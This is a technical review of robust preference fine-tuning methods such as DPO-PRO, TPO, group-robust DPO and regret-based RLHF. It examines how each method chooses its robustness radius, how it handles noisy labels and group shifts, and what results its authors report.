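Token probabilities look like the best choice for this judge. It answers with a fixed sentence that ends in the number of the better function, so nearly all the uncertainty is in that number. Asking ten times estimates the probability of each number by sampling, while a single query can return the probability itself, so Kim and colleagues could have had more precise labels with a tenth of the queries. This would work less well for a judge that reasons at length before it answers, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the judge states it. Only repeated queries would show how often the reasoning leads to a different verdict.

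A reward model scores each response individually, so a developer can reuse the score in every pair that contains the response. If the developer already uses a reward model to choose the preferred response, soft labels require no extra scoring. Otherwise, scoring can add substantial computation. Scoring UltraFeedback with Eurus takes roughly half as much arithmetic as one epoch of DPO with Phi-3-mini, which is about half the size of Eurus. The claim of negligible overhead excludes this work.

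Collecting more verdicts per label can also reduce the need for caution. The standard error of a label based on n independent verdicts is √(q(1 − q)/n), and DPO-PRO's adversary can move a label by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), so the two are equal when the radius ρ is 1/n. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows for one standard error with ten verdicts, and a radius of 0.025 does the same with 40. However, extra verdicts from the same judge reduce only random variation, not any bias the judge has.

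The money for ten human votes on one pair could instead buy one vote on each of ten pairs. The additional pairs would cover more prompts, and if similar pairs share a margin, ordinary DPO averages their votes during training. Repeated votes make more sense when new pairs are expensive, such as when every candidate needs a simulation. Kim and colleagues compare the methods on the same pairs, not at the same annotation cost, so their results do not show whether soft labels were the better use of a budget.

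### Searching for a setting

For every method except WDPO, choosing the robustness setting takes far more computing than the extra work in each training step. Trying four radii for DPO-PRO means training four models. If each radius also needs three values of β, the search takes twelve runs, compared with three for DPO. Each model then has to generate responses for evaluation, and in the public health task every generated reward function needs its own simulation. Soft labels, by contrast, have to be obtained only once, because every run can reuse them.

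A search on a small model may not carry over to a larger one. Xu and colleagues' ρ values for WDPO were thousands of times larger for GPT-2 than for the Llama models. DPO-PRO's radius has the same meaning for every model because it measures a change in probability, but the radius that works best still depends on the data. In the AAAI version, Kim and colleagues tried four radii on the public health task and found no simple relationship between the radius and performance. Without one, a developer can't predict the best radius from a few runs.

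Wu and colleagues recommend a default of 1 for β′ and report that it usually gives stable improvements. They found that the best value falls as the noise increases, and acknowledge that a new task may require a search for it. A developer who accepts whatever the default does to minority preferences can skip that search. Switching to cDPO or rDPO doesn't avoid it, because both need a value for ε.

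### The comparison with the Decision-Language Model

Kim and colleagues report running times only for a trained model in use, comparing DPO-PRO with DLM. DLM's time grows in proportion to the number of mothers because every round of revision needs another simulation. DPO-PRO's time stays constant because the fine-tuned model writes one function and stops.

This saving comes from fine-tuning, not robustness. A model trained with plain DPO writes its function in the same way and would take the same time, but Kim and colleagues leave it out of the timing comparison. They include it in the AAAI version's quality comparison. Without added noise, DPO achieved 90% of DLM's reward and DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.1 achieved 93%, so robustness made the fast option slightly better at most.

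DLM ran on Gemini 2.0, a large proprietary model, while DPO-PRO used Phi-3-mini, so the absolute times depend partly on the models and the hardware. The constant time covers only writing the reward function. Under either system, the programme still has to compute an index for every mother to decide whom to phone, and that work grows with the number of mothers.

Unlike DLM, fine-tuning also needs simulations up front to produce training data. If DLM needed 20 simulations per request, the 3,800 used for that data would be enough for 190 requests. A programme with one new request a week would take more than three and a half years to make that many, and it could probably wait for DLM each time. Kim and colleagues' stronger argument for fine-tuning is privacy, since a nonprofit with sensitive health data can run a small open model on its own computers, but plain DPO also allows this.

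## Shifts in prompts and user groups

Suppose every label in a preference dataset is correct and unanimous. In the dataset, 90% of the prompts are general requests and 10% are medical questions, but after release half of the prompts are medical. Policy E has a loss of 0.30 on general requests and 0.60 on medical questions, while policy F has 0.35 and 0.45. On the training mixture, E's average loss is 0.33 and F's is 0.36, so DPO selects E. After release, E's average rises to 0.45 and F's only to 0.40.

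DPO-PRO also selects E, because its adversary cannot change a unanimous label or the weight of a pair. F becomes the better choice if an adversary can shift more than 15% of the total weight from general to medical prompts. F is 0.03 worse than E if no shift occurs and 0.05 better if this one does.

E and F differ only because the two kinds of prompt share parameters. If each pair's margin could be set independently, its best value would not depend on how often its prompt occurred, so one model would be best for every mixture. Guarding against a new mixture would then make no difference. The stronger the trade-off between prompts, the more this protection can help or hurt.

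### Moving weight to the worst pair

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation to guard against such shifts. Their robust reward model solves

min over r of [max over D of E_D(−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))]

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and D is any reweighting of the training data within a total variation distance ρ. Robust DPO replaces this loss with the DPO loss. In robust policy optimization, the language model maximises its average reward, less the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy, on the worst distribution of prompts.

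Mandal and colleagues present all three methods as protection against new prompts. But the reward model and DPO methods are joint methods, like KLDPO, because the adversary reweights whole labelled comparisons and so can also change the balance between conflicting labels.

In each batch, the adversary moves a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. For the four losses used earlier, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 2.0, a radius of ρ = 0.2 changes the weights from 0.25 each to 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45. The average loss rises from 0.78 to 1.16. At a radius of 1, training uses only the worst pair in each batch.

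For rewards that are linear in fixed features, Mandal and colleagues prove that training comes within ε of the lowest worst-case loss after about 1/ε² steps, with batches of about 1/ε² comparisons. They prove the same for robust DPO with log-linear policies. Robust policy optimization needs only about log(1/ε) steps but batches of about 1/ε⁴. In the experiments, each GPU processed 16 comparisons at a time for the reward model. Ignoring constants, a batch of 16 gives an ε of about 0.4, more than half the loss of an untrained model.

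The theorem for the reward model also seems too strong. If one comparison in a billion conflicts with all the others, the exact adversary with a radius of 0.2 can raise its weight to 20%, but it will almost certainly never appear in a training run. The batch size in the theorem doesn't depend on how rare the worst comparisons are, so the result cannot hold for every dataset. A chi-squared adversary with the same radius could raise that comparison's weight only to about one in 70,000. In practice, small batches make the total variation adversary much milder than the exact one.

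### Results with total variation

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. The unshifted test used held-out Unified-Feedback data, and the shifted tests were HHH Alignment (comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT-Bench (conversations) and RewardBench (chat, safety and reasoning). The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model orders correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

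| Radius ρ | Reward model, unshifted | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, unshifted | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 76.5 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 76.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 75.6 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
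| 1.0 | 75.4 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

A small radius barely lowers the reward model's performance on unshifted data, but it doesn't improve performance much elsewhere either. The 0.6-point rise on RewardBench at a radius of 0.2 is about the size of the standard errors. Reasoning improved more, from 66.8% to 71.4%, but scores on the harder chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. With the larger Mistral-7B, every radius lowered the RewardBench average; the smallest drop was from 79.3% to 78.8%.

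At larger radii, the RewardBench average collapses, apparently because training becomes unstable. At a radius of 1, the mean over five runs is 46.4%, with a standard error of 8.7 points, but an appendix table lists a single run with 73.4%. Some runs therefore seem to train normally while others fail.

Robust DPO raised accuracy on unshifted data by up to 3.6 points, whereas conservatism would have lowered it. Standard DPO may have learned too little, since it reached only 60.9% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the standard reward model. Robust DPO concentrates on high-loss pairs, which makes each update larger, so a higher learning rate might have had a similar effect.

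For policy optimization, Mandal and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scaled the rewards by the adversary's weights. At a radius of 0.1, unshifted accuracy stayed at 59.8%, HHH Alignment rose from 66.9% to 68.1%, and MT-Bench rose from 59.9% to 61.6%. Larger radii did not consistently improve the results.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

An adversary who picks out single pairs will often pick errors. If the developer knows which group each comparison comes from, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead, and scattered errors within a group then matter much less. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest average loss of any group:

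min over θ of [max over g of the average DPO loss in group g]

The groups can be countries, company teams or topics. Training draws one comparison at a time and multiplies the weight of its group by

exp(η × ℓ × N/N_g)

where ℓ is the loss on that comparison, η is a step size, N is the size of the dataset and N_g is the size of the group. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the model, multiplying the gradient by the group's weight and again by N/N_g. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often.

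The weights reflect accumulated losses. With η at 0.01, if one group's loss stays 0.3 above another's, its weight relative to the other group's grows by 35% after 100 steps and 20-fold after 1,000. This growth continues until the gap in loss closes. If the gap can't close because the group's members disagree with one another, the group eventually receives nearly all the weight, although the model has little left to learn from it.

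In the opening example, this method selects F, which lowers the worst-group loss from 0.60 to 0.45 but raises the best-served group's loss from 0.30 to 0.35 and the training average from 0.33 to 0.36. The method would still select F if medical questions made up 0.1% of the data, because the adversary can put all the weight on any group, however small.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be "overly conservative" and propose a compromise:

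(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

If the average is weighted by the training shares, this selects F in the example only when χ is above one sixth. They leave the choice of χ to future work.

One test of the main method used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each prompt named the country, and Gemma-2B had to prefer that country's most popular answer to another chosen at random. Naming the country reduces the conflict between groups, because the model can answer each group differently, but it requires knowing the user's group at deployment.

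The robust version used a squared loss that aims for the same finite margin on every pair. Over five runs, it had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than the ordinary version. Ramesh and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers. The weights rose for the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order of the countries above, these are Egypt and Japan. Those countries have two of the three largest datasets, so giving more weight to small groups would not have helped them.

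In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, weighting by size did almost as well as the robust method. The robust method had a clear advantage when one group was also harder to learn. But in some of these simulations, the robust method's squared-loss version overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary training did.

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, which usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm popular for training models to reason. That algorithm samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how far its reward exceeds the group's average. It does not group users or train for a worst case.

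### Three budgets in TPO

Jian and Yang combine protection for groups, prompts and labels in TPO, which gives the adversary three budgets. The first limits how far the groups' shares can move from their training values, measured by total variation. At a radius of 0.1, a group with 3% of the data can grow to at most 13%, which avoids the extreme case in Ramesh and colleagues' objective. The prompt and label budgets described earlier apply within each group.

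The adversary can use all three budgets in full at once, because using one does not reduce the others. Separate budgets are therefore not automatically less conservative than a joint budget, unless the developer sets some of them to zero.

In each training step, TPO first moves the embeddings of the prompt tokens in the direction that raises the loss, which includes the penalty on large margins described earlier. It then raises the weights of the groups with high losses and brings the weights back within the first budget. Finally, it updates the model with the moved prompts and new weights held fixed. To first order, training on the moved prompts has the same effect as applying WDPO's squared-gradient penalty to the prompt alone, but it avoids the second differentiation.

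The prompt budget may have had little influence in the main experiments. Jian and Yang took one step of 0.001 times the gradient, and the radii they tried cap that step at lengths from 0.014 to 0.14. The smallest radius therefore limits the step only if the gradient's length exceeds 14, and the largest only if it exceeds 141. This fits their finding that accuracy improves as the radius grows from very small values and then quickly levels off.

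They also prove that the error in the trained parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), as in Xu and colleagues' bound for WDPO, but here n is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group has 3% of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.24, ignoring constants, instead of the 0.1 it would be if n counted all the comparisons.

### What the budgets protect against

The main experiments use the emotion benchmark described earlier. Jian and Yang grouped the examples into six clusters by their embeddings. For the group shift, they gave the clusters equal shares, which had originally ranged from 3% to 40%. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word with a synonym. For the preference shift, they changed the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three runs.

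| Method | No shift | No shift, worst group | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 83.46 | 82.31 | 82.06 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.93 | 83.77 | 82.84 | 84.69 | 85.02 | 84.37 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.64 | 78.28 | 82.77 | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.24 |
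| TPO, all budgets | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |

The separate budgets seem to act more as general regularisation than as protection against their own kinds of shift. Under the group shift, the three single-budget versions are within 0.2 points of one another. Under the preference shift, the prompt-only version beats the label-only version by 1.7 points. When there is no shift, the group-only version does slightly worse than DPO for the worst group, which it is meant to protect.

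The largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried, 0.2, was also too small for this test, because equal shares are a total variation distance of 0.32 from the training shares.

Without a shift, TPO matches DPO on Qwen and beats it on Llama-3.2-1B, scoring 90.57%, while WDPO does worse than DPO on both models. TPO's separate budgets may reduce accuracy less than WDPO's joint one, but WDPO also perturbs the responses and has no penalty on margins, and Jian and Yang did not test TPO with one budget for all three kinds of shift. They also searched up to 640 combinations of settings for TPO and kept the one with the best accuracy on unshifted data, which favours settings with little conservatism.

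Each component alone lowers Qwen's unshifted accuracy by 0.9 to 2.0 points, but all three together do not lower it. This is also odd, because more caution should reduce accuracy more. The standard deviation of TPO's score is 0.7 points over three runs, so part of this may be luck.

The comparison between the label-only version and WDPO is somewhat firmer than it looked in the earlier table. On unshifted data, the label-only version leads by more than three standard errors on Qwen, and it also leads on Llama-3.2-1B, where all the single-budget versions score between 89.0% and 89.8%. Under a preference shift, WDPO leads on Qwen, but all the single-budget versions beat it on Llama by at least 1.6 points. The label-only version was therefore less conservative on both models, but neither approach protected better against the shift on both.

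Tests on larger models help to separate protection from general improvement. The table gives TPO's lead over DPO in percentage points.

| Model | Lead without a shift | Average lead over the four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08 | 2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.09 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.31 | 5.24 |

For the Qwen models, TPO's lead grows when the data shift, as it should if TPO protects against shifts. For the Llama models, TPO's lead is as large or larger without a shift, so TPO seems to have trained a better model overall.

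This advantage mostly disappears on general tasks. Llama-3.2-1B trained on UltraFeedback averaged 28.8 on the Open LLM Leaderboard with TPO, 28.3 with DPO and 28.0 with WDPO. It averaged 29.0 with Dr. DPO, which has no protection against prompt or group shifts. In the same setting, TPO took about 15 minutes longer to train than DPO on two H100 GPUs, and the prompt budget accounted for about 10 of those minutes.

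### When fresh prompts are enough

The measured benefits of guarding against prompt shifts are modest and irregular. This strengthens Kim and colleagues' case for collecting fresh prompts and responses instead of guarding against shifts in them.

Reweighting works well when the developer can see what users ask. If half the logged prompts are medical, the developer can give medical pairs 5 times their original weight and general pairs 0.56 times. DPO then selects F without any adversary. With these uneven weights, 10,000 comparisons are about as informative as 3,600 drawn from the new mixture. Collecting new medical comparisons would be better, because reweighting can't add information about medicine that the dataset lacks. But each round of collection costs money, because the developer needs new responses from the current model and labels for them.

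The argument is weaker when the logs are missing or out of date. A developer about to launch in a new country has no logs from there, and one who releases a model for hospitals to run on their own computers may never see the prompts. A model can also serve many customers with different mixtures of prompts, so the average over all the logs may not describe any one customer. In these cases, a small budget for prompts or groups is reasonable if the developer can name the shift it should cover.

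Collecting fresh prompts also does not help a minority whose size the developer already knows. If 10% of users' questions are medical, DPO still selects E even if the developer knows the prompt distribution perfectly. A developer who prefers F has to decide, however much data they have, how much general users should give up for medical users.

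## Choosing the radius, and replacing worst-case loss with regret

After deciding which part of the data to guard, a developer has to choose a radius, and it helps to base it on evidence about how wrong the labels are likely to be. The developer can also change what the adversary maximises, which can matter more than the radius for preference labels.

### A radius from the number of votes

If a soft label is the average of n independent votes, a radius of 1/n lets DPO-PRO's adversary move it by one standard error, as noted earlier. To cover z standard errors, the radius has to be

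ρ = z²/n

With ten votes, 95% coverage needs a radius of about 0.38. The radius of 0.1 that Kim and colleagues used in the public health task covers one standard error of their ten-vote labels. But they also tried 0.1 on UltraFeedback, where there were no votes, so the match is probably a coincidence.

Covering 95% takes a radius of 0.38, at which DPO-PRO learns nothing from labels between 0.24 and 0.76. When eight of ten votes favour a response, the best margin is 0.21, compared with 1.39 under DPO. With nine votes, it is 0.92, compared with 2.20. A radius of 0.27 gives a one-sided 95% limit, which is enough because the adversary only moves the label against the response that the model favours.

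The rule breaks down for unanimous votes, since q(1 − q) is then zero and the label can't move. Yet if the true probability is 0.8, ten votes out of ten will still agree on that response 11% of the time. Statisticians fix the same problem in confidence intervals by using the variance at p instead of at q, which gives the Wilson interval. In DPO-PRO, the constraint would become

(p − q)² ≤ ρp(1 − p)

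A unanimous label then has a best margin of log(1/ρ), which is 2.30 at a radius of 0.1. At that radius, eight votes out of ten give a margin of 0.62, and nine give 1.19. Under the original constraint, eight votes give 0.72, nine give 1.42, and ten give no finite margin.

Either version treats each pair as if the model learned from that pair alone. If 100 similar pairs share one margin and each has ten votes, the margin is estimated from 1,000 votes, and a radius of 0.001 covers one standard error. With one vote per pair, the corrected constraint gives a radius of 1 and a best margin of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the kind of data ordinary DPO usually trains on. A radius based on the votes per pair is therefore closer to an upper limit on what sampling error can justify.

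### Bias that every vote shares

The vote count can't reveal a bias that all the votes share, so Kim and colleagues' argument about persistent noise holds for this kind of bias. Covering a bias of size b requires a radius of b²/(q(1 − q)), however many votes there are. For a bias of 0.1, this is 0.04 when the label q is 0.5, 0.06 when it is 0.8 and 0.21 when it is 0.95. Even if the bias is the same for every label, a single radius will therefore be too large for uncertain labels or too small for strong ones.

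A small audit can estimate the bias directly. Suppose a judge gives y₁ a label of 0.8 on each of 200 pairs, and a developer asks one person about each pair. If 140 of the 200 people choose y₁, the judge's labels are too high by about 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. The developer can lower those labels to 0.7. This is better than widening the ambiguity set because it uses the direction of the error as well as its size.

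### Choosing by validation

The usual alternative is to train at several radii and keep the model that does best on held-out data. The chosen radius depends on where those data come from. For pairs with a label of 0.8, the best radius is zero if the held-out votes also favour y₁ 80% of the time. If the votes come from users who favour it 60% of the time, the best radius is 0.25. If the two cases are equally likely, the best radius is 0.06, which corresponds to an average probability of 0.7.

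A developer who validates on clean data from the same annotators will therefore choose robustness only if it happens to reduce overfitting. Validating on deliberately shifted data can lead them to choose more robustness, but their choice of shift then determines the radius. Likewise, the best radius in Kim and colleagues' UltraFeedback sweep depended on the flip rate.

A few hundred comparisons from real users would be more informative than an invented shift. If the true probability is 0.7, a radius of 0.06 lowers the loss by 0.028 compared with ordinary DPO, and about 300 single votes are enough to detect that gap at two standard errors. The developer has to measure loss, because both models favour the same response and so are equally accurate. Before release, holding out one region or one group of annotators at a time is a reasonable substitute.

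Making a Wasserstein set just large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence needs no held-out data. In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's theorem, the required radius shrinks like n^(−1/m) for n samples of m-dimensional data, when m is above 2. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. Token embeddings have far more dimensions, so adding data would hardly shrink the radius. The formula also contains constants that depend on the unknown true distribution.

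Like the vote count, such rules allow only for sampling error, so with unlimited data the radius falls to zero even if the users differ from the annotators. For a preference dataset of ordinary size, choosing the radius by validation on even a small sample of user judgements seems better.

### Mixing the average with the worst case

Tsang and Shehadeh propose keeping the ambiguity set Q but giving its worst case only part of the weight:

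min over θ of [(1 − w) × average loss on the observed data + w × worst-case loss over Q]

A weight w of 0 gives ordinary training and a weight of 1 gives fully robust training. In between, the objective is still a worst case, but over a smaller set of distributions, each a mixture of the observed data, with weight 1 − w, and some distribution in Q, with weight w.

Tsang and Shehadeh prove that this set grows steadily with w if Q contains the whole straight line between the observed distribution and each of its members. KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein sets all meet this condition. The optimal value of the objective then rises with w, fastest when w is small. A developer therefore needs a w of at most one half, and usually less, to go halfway from the ordinary value to the fully robust one.

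Their main statistical guarantee concerns bias. Ordinary training tends to understate the lowest achievable loss because of the optimizer's curse, while the robust value usually overstates it. If the robust value is too high on average, some w in between gives an estimate that is right on average. Under standard assumptions, this w shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Tsang and Shehadeh acknowledge that this w is hard to find in practice, but they show that any smaller w gives an estimate no more biased than the ordinary one.

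This guarantee is about forecasting the loss, but a developer mainly wants a policy with a low loss, and the two goals can call for different values of w. Tsang and Shehadeh also bound the chance that the true loss exceeds the forecast by a given amount, and for suitable sets this bound falls exponentially as the sample size grows. They leave open which w makes the bound tightest.

Away from the limits of 0 and 1, mixing in DPO-PRO has the same effect as choosing a smaller radius. When the model favours y₁, the mixed label is q − w√(ρq(1 − q)), which is the label DPO-PRO would use with a radius of w²ρ. For example, setting w to 0.5 at a radius of 0.1 is the same as choosing a radius of 0.025.

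Mixing is more useful when the adversary can put most of the weight on a few comparisons. In the earlier KLDPO example, with a temperature of 0.005, one comparison took 76% of the weight in a batch of 128. With w at 0.1, it would take 8%. It would still count more than ten times as much as any other comparison, but a single wrong label could no longer dominate the step. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise of the same form for the worst group's loss.

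### Fixing an acceptable loss

A radius is hard to choose partly because it doesn't tell the developer how much performance it will cost. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from the cost instead. The developer sets a target loss somewhat above the ordinary minimum. Training then looks for the policy with the smallest k such that, for every distribution P,

loss under P ≤ target + k × distance from P to the observed data

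The policy must meet the target on the observed data, and its loss should rise as slowly as possible as the data shift.

For a pair with a label of 0.8, the lowest possible loss is 0.50. Suppose a developer accepts a loss of 0.55 and measures distance by the change in the label. The solution is the smallest margin that meets this target, which is 0.65. DPO-PRO would reach the same margin with a radius of 0.13, but here the developer chooses the acceptable loss directly. If the label is right, conservatism is exactly 0.05.

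The target has to be relative to what an ordinary model achieves on the same data. A loss of 0.55 is easy to reach on clear pairs and impossible on evenly split ones, where no model can get below 0.69.

No one seems to have applied robust satisficing to preference fine-tuning yet. A developer could get much of its benefit by training a DPO model, measuring its loss on held-out data, and then raising the radius of a robust method until the robust model's held-out loss exceeds the DPO model's by an agreed amount. This takes several training runs, and it limits how much robustness increases the loss without showing whether the protection is worth having.

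### Regret instead of worst-case reward

Even with a smaller radius, the model is still judged partly by losses that no model could avoid. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, fixes this by minimising the largest regret instead of the largest loss.

Suppose response A has a reward between 0.2 and 1.8, and response B has a reward between 0.4 and 0.6. Maximizing worst-case reward means choosing B, because 0.4 is more than 0.2. But choosing A loses at most 0.4 relative to B, if A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.6, while choosing B can lose 1.4 relative to A, if A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 0.4. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore means choosing A.

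A language model can also give different responses on different occasions. If it gives A with probability a, its largest expected regret is the larger of 0.4a and 1.4(1 − a). These are equal when a is about 78%, and the largest expected regret is then 0.31, compared with 0.4 for A alone.

The same change has a striking effect on DPO-PRO. Suppose the true label lies between p₁ and p₂, and let H(p) be the lowest loss that any model could achieve for a label of p. The margin with the smallest worst-case regret is

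h = (H(p₁) − H(p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)

The table compares this margin with those of DPO and DPO-PRO, using DPO-PRO's own ambiguity set at a radius of 0.1.

| Soft label q | DPO | DPO-PRO (worst-case loss) | Same set, worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.00 | 3.07 |

Replacing worst-case loss with regret removes all the caution and makes the margins slightly larger than DPO's. For a label of 0.8, the true probability may be as low as 0.67 or as high as 0.93. A margin that is too small for 0.93 is as much of a mistake as one that is too large for 0.67, and minimizing regret balances the two errors. Worst-case loss depends only on 0.67, where even a perfect model would have a high loss.

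DPO-PRO's caution therefore comes from its use of worst-case loss rather than from uncertainty about the labels. It makes sense for a developer who thinks the labels overstate preferences. If the labels could be wrong in either direction, ordinary DPO is already close to the best choice as measured by regret.

### A regret method for reward models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies regret to the older method, which trains a policy to raise its score from a separate reward model. That method risks over-optimization, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses peaks and then falls.

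Let J_P(π) be the expected reward of policy π when the reward function is drawn from a distribution P. The method solves

min over π of [max over P in Q of (max over β of J_P(β) − J_P(π))]

where β is the policy that would have been best under P. Q is a Wasserstein set around the learned reward model. A distribution over reward functions can represent users with different tastes, but the expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response. Wang and colleagues prove that Q therefore reduces to one simple set for each prompt. If the reward model gives the possible responses scores r₁, …, rₙ, the true average rewards s₁, …, sₙ can be anything that satisfies

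|s₁ − r₁| + … + |sₙ − rₙ| ≤ δ

If the policy could choose its responses to each prompt independently, the problem would split into one problem per prompt. Real models share parameters across prompts, so they can only approximate the solutions to these separate problems.

Because of the reduction to averages, the method also offers no special protection to minorities. A response that 90% of users would give a reward of 1 and 10% would give −1 counts the same as a response that everyone would give 0.8.

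### How the solution spreads probability

For a given policy, the adversary uses its whole budget δ to raise the reward of one response. It chooses the response with the highest value of rᵢ − δπᵢ, where πᵢ is the response's probability under the policy. This response scores well, but the policy rarely gives it.

The best policy gives each response other than the top-scoring one a probability of (rᵢ − t)/δ if its score rᵢ exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. As δ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability. An adversary that minimises reward, rather than maximising regret, lowers the reward of the most probable response by δ, so worst-case training divides the probability evenly among the top few responses.

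The table shows both solutions for three responses with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.

| Budget δ | Probabilities under regret | Probabilities under worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.25 | 90%, 10%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 3 | 47%, 40%, 13% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy with the same budget. This is weaker support for the regret policy than it seems, because when the ranking is correct, always giving the top response is best and neither policy's caution is needed.

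The comparison also depends on the shape of the set, and regret is the more cautious criterion when every response's reward can be wrong by up to 0.5 at the same time. The reward-minimising adversary then lowers all the rewards, which reduces every policy's expected reward by the same 0.5, so worst-case training puts 100% on the top response, just as ordinary training does. Wang and colleagues show that regret behaves here as it does in their main set with twice the budget, so regret training puts 60%, 40% and 0% on the three responses.

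### The change to the training signal

Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so the practical algorithm works with samples. It builds on GRPO, here in the usual sense of Group Relative Policy Optimization rather than Ramesh and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to each score and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. In the ideal version, the bonus is δ times a weight proportional to

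exp((rᵢ − δπᵢ)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. High-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives receive the largest bonuses, which stops the policy from dropping good alternatives too early. The bonus needs only scores and probabilities that training already produces, so the extra computation is negligible.

Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so the published algorithm replaces πᵢ with the response's share of the total probability of its group. With eₖ = exp((rₖ − δπₖ)/τ) and G responses in the group, its bonus simplifies to

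bonus = δG × eₖ / (sum over the group of eⱼ/πⱼ)

Oddly, a single improbable response can shrink the bonuses this formula gives to all the responses. For example, if 16 responses have equal scores and equal probabilities, a budget of 40 and a temperature of 2 give each a bonus of 2.5. If one is 1,000 times less probable than the others, its term dominates the sum, and the bonuses fall to 0.04 for that response and 0.01 for the rest. Gaps of this size are common, because a 7% difference in average probability per token compounds to about 1,000-fold over 100 tokens. Under this formula, the bonus would therefore usually be close to zero, and training would hardly differ from ordinary GRPO. The code may handle probabilities differently, for example by averaging over tokens.

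### A budget that grows with drift

A reward model is most reliable on text like its training data, and the policy moves away from such text as it learns. Wang and colleagues therefore let the budget grow:

δ = base budget + α × KL divergence from the initial policy

They justify this with an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error by a constant plus a multiple of the KL divergence. This is only an upper bound, so the error may not actually grow as the policy drifts. A policy that has moved far by truly improving is therefore treated as cautiously as one that has moved equally far by exploiting the reward model.

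The main text sets the base budget by comparing the reward model with a stronger one on a small sample. The appendix describes the adaptive budget without a base, which leaves the start of training unprotected. With the reported α of 10, the adaptive part reaches about 325 at a KL divergence of 32, compared with 40 for the fixed budget.

### Results against ordinary and worst-case training

The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic HH. A small reward model supplied the training scores, and a larger "gold" reward model stood in for real quality. The two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds. The table gives each method's improvements over the initial policy when its gold score was highest.

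| Method | Peak gold score | Training score at that point | KL divergence from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Reward-model ensemble, penalising disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus and adaptive budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

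The version of regret that gives the whole bonus to one response seems to have used a fixed budget, so it is the fairest comparison with worst-case training. It scored 0.38 higher than worst-case training, so the criterion matters a good deal in this setup, but it still scored 0.10 below GRPO, which has no protection. One likely reason is that a bonus of 40 for one response in 16 is much larger than the differences among the other fifteen, so GRPO discourages them all about equally.

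Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of worst-case training to excessive pessimism, but the other columns don't fit that explanation well. An overly cautious policy should stay close to its starting point or earn a low training score. The worst-case policy moved as far as the best regret policy and earned the same training score, but its gold score was little more than half as high. Penalising the most probable response may have pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model overrated.

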